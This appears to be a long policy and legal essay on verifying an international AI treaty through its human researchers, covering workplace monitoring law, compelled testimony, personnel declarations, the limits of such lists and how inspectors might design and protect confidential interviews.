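Congress might pass the law that was missing in 1958, but would have to draft it narrowly. In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), the Court struck down a statute that denied passports to members of communist organisations, regardless of what they knew or intended or where they were going. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), it let the government revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents. A ban on everyone with AI expertise would look more like the statute in *Aptheker* than the revocation in *Agee*.

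### Monitoring at work

Article 17 of the Covenant prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, and Article 8 of the European Convention protects private life and correspondence. These rights also apply at work. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had secretly recorded an engineer's messages on an account meant for communicating with customers, including intimate messages to his fiancée, and dismissed him for using the account privately. The European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy. They had not checked whether the company had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method.

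Scher proposes that inspectors oversee monitoring software on researchers' work computers. Such software could probably meet this standard if staff knew what it recorded and the law limited who could read the records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires employers to have a legal basis for collecting personal data and to collect only what is necessary. Consent is a weak basis because few employees can safely refuse their employer, so a government would do better to pass a law requiring the monitoring.

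Staff may also have a collective say in how they are monitored. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, a body that employees elect, before it introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. The council has no such right where a statute has already settled the matter. It would therefore have little to negotiate if a law specified the software, but a lot if the law imposed only a general duty to monitor.

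American employers can usually monitor company devices if they tell their staff. But when the government orders the monitoring, the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches also apply. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways under federal safety rules as government searches. It upheld the tests, without requiring suspicion of any particular worker, because an impaired worker could cause a disaster. A government could make the same argument about dangerous AI, but it would have to show that monitoring researchers reduced the danger.

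Whether monitoring people is necessary also depends on what inspectors can learn from machines. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that with serious effort, states could probably verify rules on computing in data centres within a few years. A researcher's lawyer could then argue that inspectors should monitor chips instead of people. The government's best reply would be that some useful research needs only a few chips, which inspectors might never find.

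### Lie detectors and emotion recognition

The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to require, request or suggest a lie detector test, or to use the results of one. The Act covers voice stress analysers and similar devices, so it would probably cover AI lie-detection software too.

The Act exempts government employers and lets federal agencies test some contractors who do defence or intelligence work. Scher notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraphs for all their personnel. A private company may also request a test while investigating a specific loss, such as industrial espionage, if it reasonably suspects the employee. The company can't dismiss an employee merely for refusing the test.

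Because the Act regulates employers, it might not stop an international inspectorate from offering polygraph tests. Under Labor Department rules, a company may give a worker time off for a police polygraph. A company would still break the law if it pressed its researchers to take the inspectorate's test.

The EU's AI Act prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission reads the safety exception narrowly, as covering life and health but not property. A government could argue that stopping dangerous AI protects life, although a court might expect a more direct threat. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security, and some used by international organisations that cooperate with European governments on law enforcement. A treaty inspectorate might not qualify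 for either exemption.

Lie detection doesn't necessarily count as emotion recognition under the AI Act, which separately lists polygraphs as high-risk tools that police may use under certain conditions. Software that compares a transcript with purchase records uses no biometric data, so the ban on emotion recognition wouldn't cover it. Inspectors would lose little by not analysing faces and voices, since polygraphs are poor screening tools and contradictions with documents are a better sign of lying.

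### What governments can already compel

In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that, according to an FTC spokesperson, people at other AI companies had received such demands too.

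An FTC demand carries more legal force than an invitation to testify. If a witness ignores the demand, the agency can ask a court to enforce it, and disobeying the court's final order is contempt. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Called to Testify in House on China-Backed Cyberattack* (2025) describes one such invitation, in which a congressional committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to appear.

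The statute, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, lets the FTC demand testimony from anyone who may have relevant information, including a junior engineer. The demand must state what conduct is under investigation and which law applies. The witness can ask the agency to change or withdraw it within 20 days or before the deadline for complying, whichever comes first.

Witnesses testify under oath, and the investigator must exclude everyone except the witness, the witness's lawyer, the officer taking the testimony and a stenographer. The employer therefore has no right to attend, although it could pay for the lawyer. Witnesses can correct the transcript and normally buy a copy, but the FTC may limit them to reading it if there is good cause. An inspectorate could use a similar rule so that witnesses have no copy for a government to demand.

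杨's *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度，官员称不会妨碍AI主导地位*, citing the New York Post, reports that an FTC official said existing law was sufficient for the agency's investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. That is plausible for suspected consumer harm, but the FTC's power covers unfair or deceptive business practices and antitrust violations. It could not question researchers just because a treaty body wanted to know about a secret government laboratory. Congress would have to create a separate power for that.

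### What a witness can refuse to answer

An American witness may refuse to answer if the answer could help convict her of a crime. The government can override the refusal by granting immunity, which stops prosecutors from using her testimony or any evidence it leads them to. Such immunity could suit an inspectorate that mainly wants to know what a state is doing. European law also limits how prosecutors can use compelled answers. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found a trial unfair because prosecutors had used statements that a company executive had been legally obliged to give to government inspectors.

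Immunity in one country does not prevent prosecution in another. In *United States v. Balsys* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that fear of a foreign prosecution does not normally entitle a witness to stay silent. But it left room for an exception if allied countries adopted similar criminal laws and the United States granted immunity to obtain evidence for those countries. An AI treaty that required every party to outlaw the same research might create that situation. It would be safer for the treaty to make immunity granted by one member binding on all.

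Trade secrets are a weaker reason for refusing to answer. A confidentiality agreement doesn't normally defeat a lawful subpoena, though a court can limit who sees the answers. Researchers who speak voluntarily take a greater risk. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who confidentially report a suspected violation of law to federal, state or local officials, but it does not mention international inspectors. The law implementing the treaty would need to add them, or an employer could sue a researcher for answering their questions.

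### Security clearance as consent

Nuclear and intelligence staff accept much closer scrutiny than any law imposes on ordinary researchers. Applicants for an American security clearance have long had to list ten years of employment and seven years of foreign travel on the standard form. Clearance holders normally need approval for private trips abroad.

Anyone who dislikes these terms can in principle take a job that doesn't need a clearance, but if an agreement covered all frontier AI research, refusing them would mean leaving the field. The European Court of Human Rights doubted that even Russian military and security staff had freely given up their right to travel. It pointed out that they could not influence the standard contracts they signed, and called the supposed waiver "neither unambiguous nor fully consensual".

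Private nuclear plants are a better model, because the government can require checks there without treating workers as volunteers. American rules require background checks and psychological assessments for people with unescorted access to a plant, and supervisors must watch for troubling behaviour. German law also requires reliability checks on nuclear workers. A government could impose similar checks on anyone who wanted access to a very large computing cluster or the weights of a dangerous model.

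American courts have accepted checks on civilian scientists too. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), 28 California Institute of Technology employees who did unclassified work at a NASA laboratory objected to questions about drug treatment and their general suitability. The Supreme Court upheld the questions, partly because the government was managing its own facility and had to protect the answers from disclosure. The first reason would not apply to private AI laboratories. Neither model gives a government obvious leverage over researchers who have left the field and no longer want access.

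### Five years of one researcher's records

Suppose an inspectorate in Vienna asks for five years of travel and employment data on a German researcher. She left a leading AI team 18 months ago, just before the treaty took effect, and has published nothing since.

Germany would first need a statute authorising the request. Her former employer could then supply her job titles, employment dates and records of her business trips, but it would know little about her holidays. Germany has no complete record of its citizens' journeys to neighbouring countries. Airlines send passenger data to the authorities, but in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice limited the use of this data to terrorism and serious crime, and ruled that governments may not keep every passenger's data for five years. She would probably have to list her private trips herself.

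A judge would also ask why the inspectors needed all five years. Earlier jobs could show whether she had the skills for a banned project, but a holiday three years before the ban would reveal almost nothing about a violation. A court might well allow five years of employment history but only 18 months of travel history, limited to countries and dates unless the inspectors had a specific reason to ask for more.

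The GDPR would also restrict sending the data to an international organisation in Vienna. Although Austria is in the EU, the regulation treats such a transfer like one to a country outside it. The treaty itself could provide the necessary safeguards if they were strong enough. In 2017 the Court of Justice blocked a draft agreement on sending passenger data to Canada because its safeguards were inadequate.

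The researcher would also need somewhere to complain, since international organisations usually have immunity from national courts. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the European Space Agency's immunity, partly because the people suing it had other reasonable ways to protect their rights. The AI inspectorate's immunity would be easier to defend if an independent panel could order it to correct or delete her data.

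An American's travel would be easier to reconstruct. The US government keeps its citizens' border crossing records for up to 15 years, though these may not show where someone went after landing abroad. The Privacy Act limits disclosure, but Congress could authorise sharing the records under the treaty. Phone location data could help fill the gaps but would be harder to get, because the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of it.

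Her employer could supply her job history if state law and her contract allowed it. If the employer refused, officials would need a subpoena, which the employer could challenge in court. Her tax records would also list her employers, but federal law allows those records to be disclosed only to specified recipients, which would not include the new inspectorate.

Joining a treaty would not remove the constitutional limits. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required inspectors to have a search warrant if the owner of an American site refused to let them in. Senators would probably want similar protection for researchers' homes and personal devices.

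### Repression and time limits

Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, governments could misuse verification for political repression, surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research. A list of AI experts, their travel and their foreign contacts would help a government find dissidents, and could also help it find researchers who had fled to another country.

Democracies have also misjudged scientists. In 1950 American authorities withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California, over alleged communist ties. They stopped him from leaving for five years, then let him go to China, where he helped build its missile programme.

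The US Justice Department brought several cases against academics over undisclosed links to Chinese institutions under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. If researchers had to report five years of travel and contacts, an honest omission could likewise expose them to prosecution.

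Even a lawful investigation can look selective. Curi reports that Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Anthropic has an interest in calling the FTC's investigation disproportionate, and the FTC is also investigating OpenAI. But 杨 reports that the investigation extends to the AI evaluator METR. Independent evaluators might be more reluctant to criticise a government that could demand their records.

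Supporters of narrow rules can reply that intelligence agencies will watch leading researchers anyway. Under a treaty, researchers could at least learn what information inspectors held about them and correct mistakes. This argument would be stronger if open monitoring replaced secret surveillance, but Scher recommends using both.

Some safeguards would hinder inspectors little. The law could forbid governments from using data collected under the treaty for immigration decisions or unrelated prosecutions, and require the inspectorate to delete records that produced no useful leads. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. The same judge could review requests for records of a person's private travel. Keeping the data from other governments would be harder, because they would want to see the evidence before accusing a state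 of a violation.

Hackers could obtain any records the inspectorate kept. In 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people, including the spouses of some applicants. Collecting less information would limit the damage from a similar theft.

Time limits could restrain the powers, but a treaty might have to last for decades, and legislators often renew temporary laws. In 2001 the US Congress gave investigators broad access to business records under section 215 of the Patriot Act. The power was due to expire in 2005, but Congress extended it repeatedly until it lapsed in 2020. The deadlines still mattered, because when the power was about to expire in 2015, Congress stopped the government from using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk.

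## Declaring who works on frontier AI

Inspectors can't ask to interview a researcher or see her records until they know she exists. Iraq had to name everyone who had worked on its weapons programmes, and the list it gave Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, was badly incomplete. An AI agreement would need a more complete personnel declaration, and most of the people on it would work for private companies.

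### What Article IX provides

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. The treaty would ban or closely monitor research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

Article IX of the draft covers how to check that researchers obey the restrictions. Each country would need an agency that keeps in touch with people working close to the restricted topics. The agency would explain the rules, punish violations and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. For example, an engineer who stumbled on a much cheaper way to train models while building a medical tool could report it to the agency.

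An international office would then check compliance. It could, for example, interview researchers, monitor their employment or place auditors in selected organisations. The two published versions of the article differ on the details. In Scher and colleagues' paper, the United States and China provide the interviewers and auditors, and the monitoring covers only employment status. In the web version from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a new international agency provides them, and the monitoring also covers researchers' whereabouts.

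Information on people's whereabouts could reveal more than reports of job changes, but it is so private that a court would be much more likely to block its collection than a duty to report job changes.

Neither version of Article IX requires a country to hand over a list of researchers. In practice the country would have to provide one, because monitors can't track researchers' employment without knowing who the researchers are.

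The auditors would work full-time at places such as former AI companies and projects that are hard to distinguish from banned research. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor in the building every day might notice that eight people sit in an office where the declaration lists five.

Scher expects that an agreement would also require "high-risk" organisations and researchers to declare themselves. These are the ones most likely to do important banned research, because they have the expertise and resources or because their permitted work is similar to it. OpenAI and Anthropic would count as high-risk even if they only ran their existing models.

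### Numbers without names

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but its members have agreed to exchange information every year. On the United Nations' *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures* (2012), a state reports how many people work at each of its main biological defence facilities. It divides them into military and civilian, and into scientists, engineers, technicians and support staff. It also lists their scientific disciplines and gives an approximate number of contractors. It doesn't have to name the staff, but it must list the facility's recent publications with their authors, which identifies some of the staff.

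AI companies could report similar totals without exposing anyone to foreign recruiters or assassins. If a company had 40 people working on pretraining before a ban and 60 afterwards, inspectors would know to ask why. But if a government moved five leading researchers to a secret project and replaced them with five beginners, the total would stay the same, and inspectors would need names to notice the change.

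The biological returns also show that voluntary declarations may achieve little. Shearer, Potter and colleagues explain in *BWC confidence-building measures* that the returns are not legally binding and that until 2021 fewer than half of the member states submitted one in any year. States submitted 104 in 2023 and made only 31 public. The convention has no body to analyse them, so a false total could go unnoticed.

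### Who would be on the list

A declaration would be easier to apply if it were based on access rather than skills, because nobody knows exactly who has the right skills. American regulations in the eCFR on dangerous pathogens and toxins require individual approval for anyone with access to them, including people who are merely able to get hold of them. Another part of the eCFR requires laboratories to keep a current list of approved people and record who enters the restricted areas and when.

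For AI, such a rule could cover anyone able to start a large training run, change its code or copy the finished model's weights, including system administrators who never publish research. A possible threshold comes from the draft treaty, which would require approval for training runs of more than 10²² calculations and ban those of more than 10²⁴.

The access rule would miss people who had left the field, so the declaration should also include anyone who had such access in the years before the treaty. It could cover specialists who might help a state defeat the monitoring of its chips, too. Academics interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that there are 100 to 200 hardware security researchers in the United States and at least 200 serious ones in Europe, which is few enough to list.

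Listing everyone outside research who might notice a violation would be much harder. Baker and colleagues note that the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud division each have about 100,000 employees. Companies like these might need to declare only their staff totals and the names of people in the most relevant jobs.

### Contents and checks

Article IX doesn't specify what a country would report about each person. A useful declaration might have these entries:

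| Entry | Why inspectors would want it | What they could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Name and employer | To recognise the person in other records | Payroll, publications |
| Role | To see whether she could lead a training run or only maintain the computers | Contract, pay, technical questions |
| Project | To see whether the work is legal | Research plans, code changes, lists of authors |
| Start and end dates, and next employer | To notice several specialists leaving together | Payroll, building entry records |
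| Access to computing | To see how large a model she could train | Computing accounts, chip use |

Mismatches between the declaration and people's recorded activity could matter. Someone who uses a large cluster but isn't on the declaration may be a contractor the company forgot to list, or may belong to a hidden team. A declared employee who is paid but rarely enters the building or logs in may be working somewhere else.

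Baker and colleagues suggest checking that people have the knowledge their supposed role requires, and that staff numbers are normal for that kind of work. They also propose financial audits to see whether an organisation's cash flows are consistent. A company that pays 300 engineers but declares 200 would have to explain the difference.

Inspectors could extend the test that Iraq's list failed by using the overlap between two lists to estimate how many people are missing from both. Suppose the payroll has 900 technical staff, 600 people have computing accounts, and 540 are on both lists. The payroll then includes 90 per cent of the account holders. If it also includes 90 per cent of the technical staff without accounts, there are 1,000 technical staff in all. The two lists together have 960 names, so about 40 people are on neither.

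Most of these records belong to the employer, who could falsify several at once. Publications and a foreign cloud provider's accounts would be better evidence, as foreign suppliers' records were in Iraq.

### Signed statements and monitored devices

Scher also proposes that high-risk organisations regularly submit a statement that nobody there is doing or planning banned research. At least five employees from different divisions might sign it. The proposal follows the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, under which American chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' financial reports and face criminal penalties for false statements.

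A company with a secret project could pick five signatories who knew nothing about it, so inspectors should choose the signatories. If 20 of 1,000 employees knew about the project, five random signatories would have about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Over two years of quarterly statements, with a new random choice each time, the chance would rise to about 55 per cent. Anyone chosen who knew about the project would have to refuse to sign, report the project or commit a crime by signing.

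Scher thinks such statements would take little effort but would not work against a highly competent adversary. If the government ran the project, employees would have little reason to fear prosecution for protecting it.

Scher proposes monitoring software for researchers' work devices. Many employers already run such software to detect hacked computers or leaks of confidential data, so the main change would be that outside inspectors oversee it. To protect privacy, a program could scan the records automatically and show inspectors only activity that looked like banned research.

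A researcher could evade the software by using a personal laptop. Scher therefore suggests some staff could work in secured rooms where personal devices are banned. Employers already use network activity and entry records to catch people secretly working a second job, and the same records might expose a researcher whose second job was on a government AI project.

Scher lists twelve measures for declared organisations in rough order of priority, weighing costs against benefits. Automated code review comes first, followed by auditors and monitoring software. Signed statements come sixth and secured rooms last. Code review could detect a new training method no matter who wrote it, but only in code the organisation submits.

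### The people who are not on the list

Harack and colleagues make the strongest objection to relying on such measures. A state could give inspectors a very convincing account of what a particular team does, but it would find it very hard to prove that no other team exists. Even if AI systems continuously monitored everyone on the list, the state would still have to prove that nobody else could break the agreement. It could also pressure the listed people without inspectors seeing it, for example through loyalty tests and threats.

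The Soviet biological weapons programme showed how large a hidden workforce can be. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes a programme of 40 to 50 facilities that violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the day it took effect in 1975. Some of the facilities belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In October 1989 the director of a major facility defected to Britain, and in March 1990 Britain and the United States formally asked the Soviet government to end the programme.

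Biopreparat suggests that a government could give the real names of many of its weapons scientists while lying about their projects. It doesn't prove that a well-checked list would have failed, because the Soviet Union hid its programme without having to deceive inspectors. Inspectors also can't rely on a country's leaders to know everything. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it to American and British leaders, but Leitenberg writes that Soviet military officials habitually lied to him too.

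An honest state has the opposite problem of proving that it has no secret programme. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, but until 1971 American agencies fed Soviet intelligence false messages that a secret programme continued. Soviet intelligence apparently never found a possible site for it, but a failed search couldn't prove that the programme didn't exist.

Statistics don't solve the problem of deliberate omissions. The estimate that 40 people are missing from both lists assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other. That may be roughly true of clerical errors, but a government that wanted to hide 40 more people would keep them off both lists, and the estimate would still be 40.

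Harack and colleagues also warn that a system with full access to key researchers' work would be an extremely valuable target for spies and hackers. A rival could use even a simple list of names, projects and computing access to decide whom to recruit or blackmail. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the United States and China wouldn't have to steal this list, because the treaty's technical body would pass everything it received to both countries. Their separate verification efforts would build on their intelligence agencies. Britain or France might hesitate to name its best researchers on those terms.

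Harack and colleagues would put more effort into monitoring computers than people, because accounting for all advanced AI chips is much easier than accounting for everyone who might know something. This argument is good for large training runs but weaker for research that needs only a few chips.

### What a list adds

Supporters of a declaration can reply that it makes hiding someone a violation in itself. Inspectors who found a hidden team would only have to prove that its members belonged on the list. Without a declaration, they would have to prove that the team's research was banned, and the team could say that it was building a medical tool. Harack and colleagues accept that looking for omissions can help deter cheating.

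The treaty would have to allow for honest mistakes. If 5,000 people were on the lists, 15 per cent of them changed jobs each year and employers misreported 2 per cent of the moves, there would be 15 errors a year. A period for corrections would let inspectors concentrate on omissions that a state failed to fix or couldn't explain.

Punishing an omission could be harder than proving it. Under the draft treaty, the whole Executive Council must agree to any inspection of a suspected site. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory.

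Interviewers can also sample people from the list, and those people may know who is missing. Baker and colleagues point out that members of an incomplete group, or one that includes impostors, could report the deception. Suppose a government leaves out a researcher who has worked with 30 of the 5,000 people on its list. If inspectors interview 500 people from the list at random, they have about a 96 per cent chance of reaching at least one of those 30.

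The colleague would still have to mention her, and might honestly believe she had left to start a company. This check would also miss people who had trained inside the secret project and never worked with anyone on the list. It would probably work best in the first years of a treaty, when most experts' past careers would still be well known.

The objection that a personnel list may be incomplete is strongest for a long-term ban on research towards superintelligence. A few dozen people might be enough to break the ban, and a government that expected a decisive advantage would try hard to hide them. Inspectors should not treat a list in which they find no omissions as proof of compliance.

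A list would be more useful for an agreement on how known companies test their models, because leaving out a few employees would gain a state very little. For a joint research centre, the list could be nearly complete, because the countries running the centre could refuse entry and computing accounts to anyone not listed. A list would be moderately useful for a limit on very large training runs, because for now a violator would probably need many staff.

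Even under a research ban, a list could help inspectors watch established companies, which would have the people and equipment to resume banned work quickly. It would be much less useful for exposing a secret government project, or an academic who broke the ban out of conviction and never declared herself. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding covert projects.

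## Designing interviews for an AI agreement

A personnel declaration gives inspectors names, but it doesn't specify whom they should interview, where, or what they may ask. Since 2024, several papers on verifying AI agreements have proposed interviewing AI staff, but most cover the idea in a few lines within a longer list of methods. The missing details matter because almost anything that makes an interview more likely to reveal a violation also makes it harder for a state to accept.

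### The proposals and their critics

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes two purposes for interviews. Inspectors visiting an AI developer would ask key staff about security concerns, working from a list of topics but free to follow up on unexpected answers. Regular interviews would also let potential whistleblowers meet an outsider if their state had blocked other channels. The paper notes that doing the banned work in an organisation that hasn't registered as an AI developer would be an easy way to evade such inspections.

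In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) added the conditions that interviews take place in neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety, and cover only compliance with the treaty. They thought states could set this up in less than a year. They also pointed out that most technical checks can confirm only narrow claims about a model, while an employee can tell inspectors whether her company is keeping a loosely worded safety promise.

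Baker and colleagues worked out the practical arrangements in the most detail, though mainly for whistleblowers. They also expect interviews to protect the technical checks. A state that wanted to defeat monitoring devices on its chips would need people to find weaknesses in the devices or tamper with the hardware, and each of them would be a possible witness. Scher would ask researchers and officials whether anyone had done banned research since the treaty took effect. He ranks interviews fourth of eight ways to find or prevent covert projects.

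Harack and colleagues doubt that interviews would work when the stakes are high. A treaty can require people to tell the truth, but the state can keep those who know of a violation away from inspectors, give the secret work only to loyal staff, and threaten their families in private. They also think no state with important secrets would accept interviews thorough enough to expose a violation, because the same questions could expose those secrets. They think interviews across an organisation could be more than sufficient when less is at stake.

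The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Baker and colleagues also call the effectiveness of interviews unclear, and they focus on projects that use thousands of chips for months and typically involve hundreds of people. Harack and colleagues consider a government that can limit knowledge of its project to a few people it trusts. Interviews are much more promising for detecting the large projects. Against a government like the one Harack and colleagues describe, they might still force it to keep its team small and isolated, which would slow the work.

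### Choosing whom to interview

The inspectorate has to choose the witnesses, because otherwise a state could send only people who know nothing. Random selection is hard to manipulate and doesn't imply that anyone is under suspicion, but most of the people selected will have nothing to report. The state should not be allowed to send substitutes. If someone is ill or abroad, inspectors can interview them once they are available.

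Suppose a state declares 2,000 staff, 40 of them know of a violation, and inspectors draw 60 names at random. They have about a 71 per cent chance of drawing at least one of the 40. But that person still has to reveal the violation, on purpose or by mistake. If each person who knows would do so with a probability of 0.1, the chance of discovery is only about 11 per cent. The general formula is approximately

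P(discovery) ≈ 1 − (1 − *nq*/*N*)ᴷ,

where *N* is the number of people on the list, *n* the number interviewed, *K* the number on the list who know, and *q* the chance that one of them reveals the violation if interviewed.

The formula assumes that each person's silence is independent of everyone else's. The last column of the table instead assumes that, with the same probability *q*, all 40 would talk if interviewed, and that otherwise none would.

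| Case | Chance of drawing someone who knows | Discovery if people act independently | Discovery if all would talk or none would |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 interviews, 40 know, *q* = 0.1 | 71% | 11% | 7% |
| 200 interviews | 99% | 33% | 10% |
| All 2,000 interviewed | 100% | 99% | 10% |
| Only 5 know | 14% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| *q* = 0.3 | 71% | 30% | 21% |
| 60 drawn from a group of 200 that includes all 40 | 100% | 71% | 10% |
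| All 40 left off the list | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The value of *q* is invented, and nobody has measured it for scientists working under government orders. Lie detection experiments don't provide it either, because the participants who lie in them have little to lose.

More interviews help a great deal if people act independently. If one security office has vetted and briefed the whole team, even 2,000 interviews can't raise the chance of discovery above 10 per cent. The real chance probably lies between the two columns, so at some point inspectors would gain more by making witnesses less afraid than by interviewing more of them. Interviews can't help if the state leaves all 40 people off the list, so inspectors need to check the list first.

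Inspectors can improve their chances of learning about a violation by guessing who would know about it. Baker and colleagues list likely witnesses for different violations. Engineers on a declared project could notice that the state had described it falsely. The people who manage a known computing cluster might notice if it were running undeclared work. A hidden data centre would also involve builders, suppliers, guards and the office staff who handled the contracts.

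In the table, drawing from the right group of 200 raises the chance of discovery from 11 to 71 per cent. Drawing from the wrong group would reduce it to zero and show the state what the inspectors suspected. Inspectors could reduce both risks by choosing half the names at random and half by role.

As AI agents replace staff, inspectors will have fewer people to interview. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and try to report them. A state could have someone remove this behaviour, but that person could then become a witness.

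### Hiding who spoke

A witness is safest if the state can't tell that she revealed anything. Baker and colleagues propose that staff visit the inspectorate routinely and that every visit last the same amount of time, because a three-hour visit would stand out if the others took one hour. If inspectors later searched a building, the state couldn't tell from the visits alone who had told them about it.

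This protects a witness less well when the draw is small, because the state can ignore everyone who didn't know of the violation. In the example, the 60 people interviewed would include an average of 1.2 of the 40 who knew. About half of the draws that included any of the 40 would include exactly one, and a search soon afterwards would reveal her as the source.

Inspectors could wait until they had seen more people. After eight quarterly draws of 60, they would have met about nine of the 40, but a lead from the first draw would be nearly two years old. It would be better to see everyone, and eight one-hour visits each working day would cover all 2,000 people in a year. A small office could manage that, but it would be impractical for the largest chip and cloud companies.

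Routine visits would also make refusals easier to interpret. In Iraq, scientists refused private interviews even though the stockpiles that inspectors were looking for no longer existed. If thousands of people in several countries attended interviews every year, inspectors would at least know how often people refuse for ordinary reasons.

Harack and colleagues describe an extreme way to protect both the witness and the state's secrets. Each person enters a secure neutral building and answers yes or no to whether a violation has occurred, and both sides learn only the combined result. They point out that the state could still threaten to punish the whole group if anyone answered yes. Inspectors would also not learn where to look, and one mistaken or mischievous person could cause a false alarm.

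### The room and the people in it

Baker and colleagues suggest holding secure conversations with staff in a building that the inspectorate guards, close to the company's offices. Staff could walk there, so frequent visits would be easy. But the state could watch the entrance and would have years to try to bug the rooms. A building in a third country would be harder to bug, but the state could refuse to let staff travel, and long trips are hard to make routine. A nearby building therefore seems better for regular interviews. Staff who asked would also have the right to a second interview abroad and could bring their families.

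The proposals differ most on who should be in the room. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This concern is reasonable if the inspectors come from a rival power, because they could use the meeting to recruit a spy or ask for trade secrets. But an official who can hear the answers is a minder, whatever his purpose, and his presence would remove the privacy that Scher and Thiergart want.

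Baker and colleagues offer a way around this, in which the witness tells the state afterwards about any misconduct by the inspectors. If the two sides settle in advance what inspectors may ask, she can report any question that went beyond what was agreed. The state could therefore stay out of the room, and the witness could bring a lawyer from a list both sides had approved. However, an employer that is allowed to ask about the questions will probably ask about the answers too. It will also use the questions to prepare the next witness.

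### Questions that protect secrets

Inspectors can often find out whether a project is legal without learning how it works. Baker and colleagues would let staff describe a possible violation in general terms and explain where to look for evidence, but not hand over models, data or code. Under such a rule, an inspector could ask an engineer which training runs she worked on in March, who else used the cluster and whether her project's description was correct, but not why her training method needed fewer chips than a competitor's.

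The narrower the scope of an interview, the more easily witnesses can rehearse, and if the treaty listed the exact questions, they could memorise every reply. The treaty should instead list permitted subjects, such as dates, places, colleagues and chip use, and let the inspector word the questions. Answers on these subjects could still reveal valuable information, since a competitor may be able to infer a project's importance from the number of chips assigned to it. A witness who thought a question went beyond the permitted subjects could decline to answer, and a joint panel could rule on it later.

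Inspectors should also ask about events rather than opinions. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on the use of AI models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, and METR also criticised the framing and level of detail of the questions. Earlier METR research had shown that it was hard to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. Inspectors can check an engineer's answer about what ran on a cluster last Tuesday, whereas asking her if her company is complying with a treaty requires her to interpret both the treaty and the company's conduct.

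Baker and colleagues describe a way for staff to check a state's declaration without showing it to the inspectors. Combined with questions about computer logs, it could work like this:

1. Before the interview, the state loads a laptop with the parts of its declaration that concern the witness's work, such as training code and the chips assigned to each project.
2. The inspector takes a digital fingerprint of the files. This reveals nothing about their contents but confirms that they match the declaration the state submitted elsewhere.
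3. The inspector asks the witness what she worked on and when, before she sees the files.
4. She reads the files while one representative of each side watches her use the laptop. Neither can see the screen.
5. She tells the inspector in private whether anything is wrong, without describing the technical details.

The third step, an addition to their proposal, uses the tactic of holding back evidence so that a liar has to commit to an account before he sees the files. Inspectors could then compare his account with the chip logs.

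### Recording, follow-up and protection

Inspectors would want to record interviews for later analysis, but a stolen recording could identify a witness. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but a hostile intelligence service would try much harder to get an inspectorate's files.

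Neither the state nor the witness should receive a copy of the recording. The inspectorate could keep recordings on computers with no outside connection and, after a few months, delete those that had produced no leads. On the day of the interview, it could give both sides a digital fingerprint of the recording, which would reveal nothing about the contents but would let them check later that nobody had altered it. Deleting recordings could lose useful evidence, because an answer that seemed harmless may look different a year later when a new document turns up.

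Most leads would probably be false. If one in 50 honest employees said something that seemed to contradict the logs, 60 interviews would produce about 1.2 false leads on average. In the example with 40 people who know, the same interviews would produce 0.12 real ones. Inspectors would follow about ten false leads for each real one. They should check each lead quietly against power use, purchases and other testimony before accusing anyone. Baker and colleagues propose rewarding whistleblowers only after their claims are independently confirmed, which discourages invented stories.

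If inspectors search a building the day after a witness reports it, they may find evidence but expose her. Waiting protects her but gives the state time to clean up the site. If inspectors already visited several sites each month, they could add the suspect building to the next round without attracting much attention.

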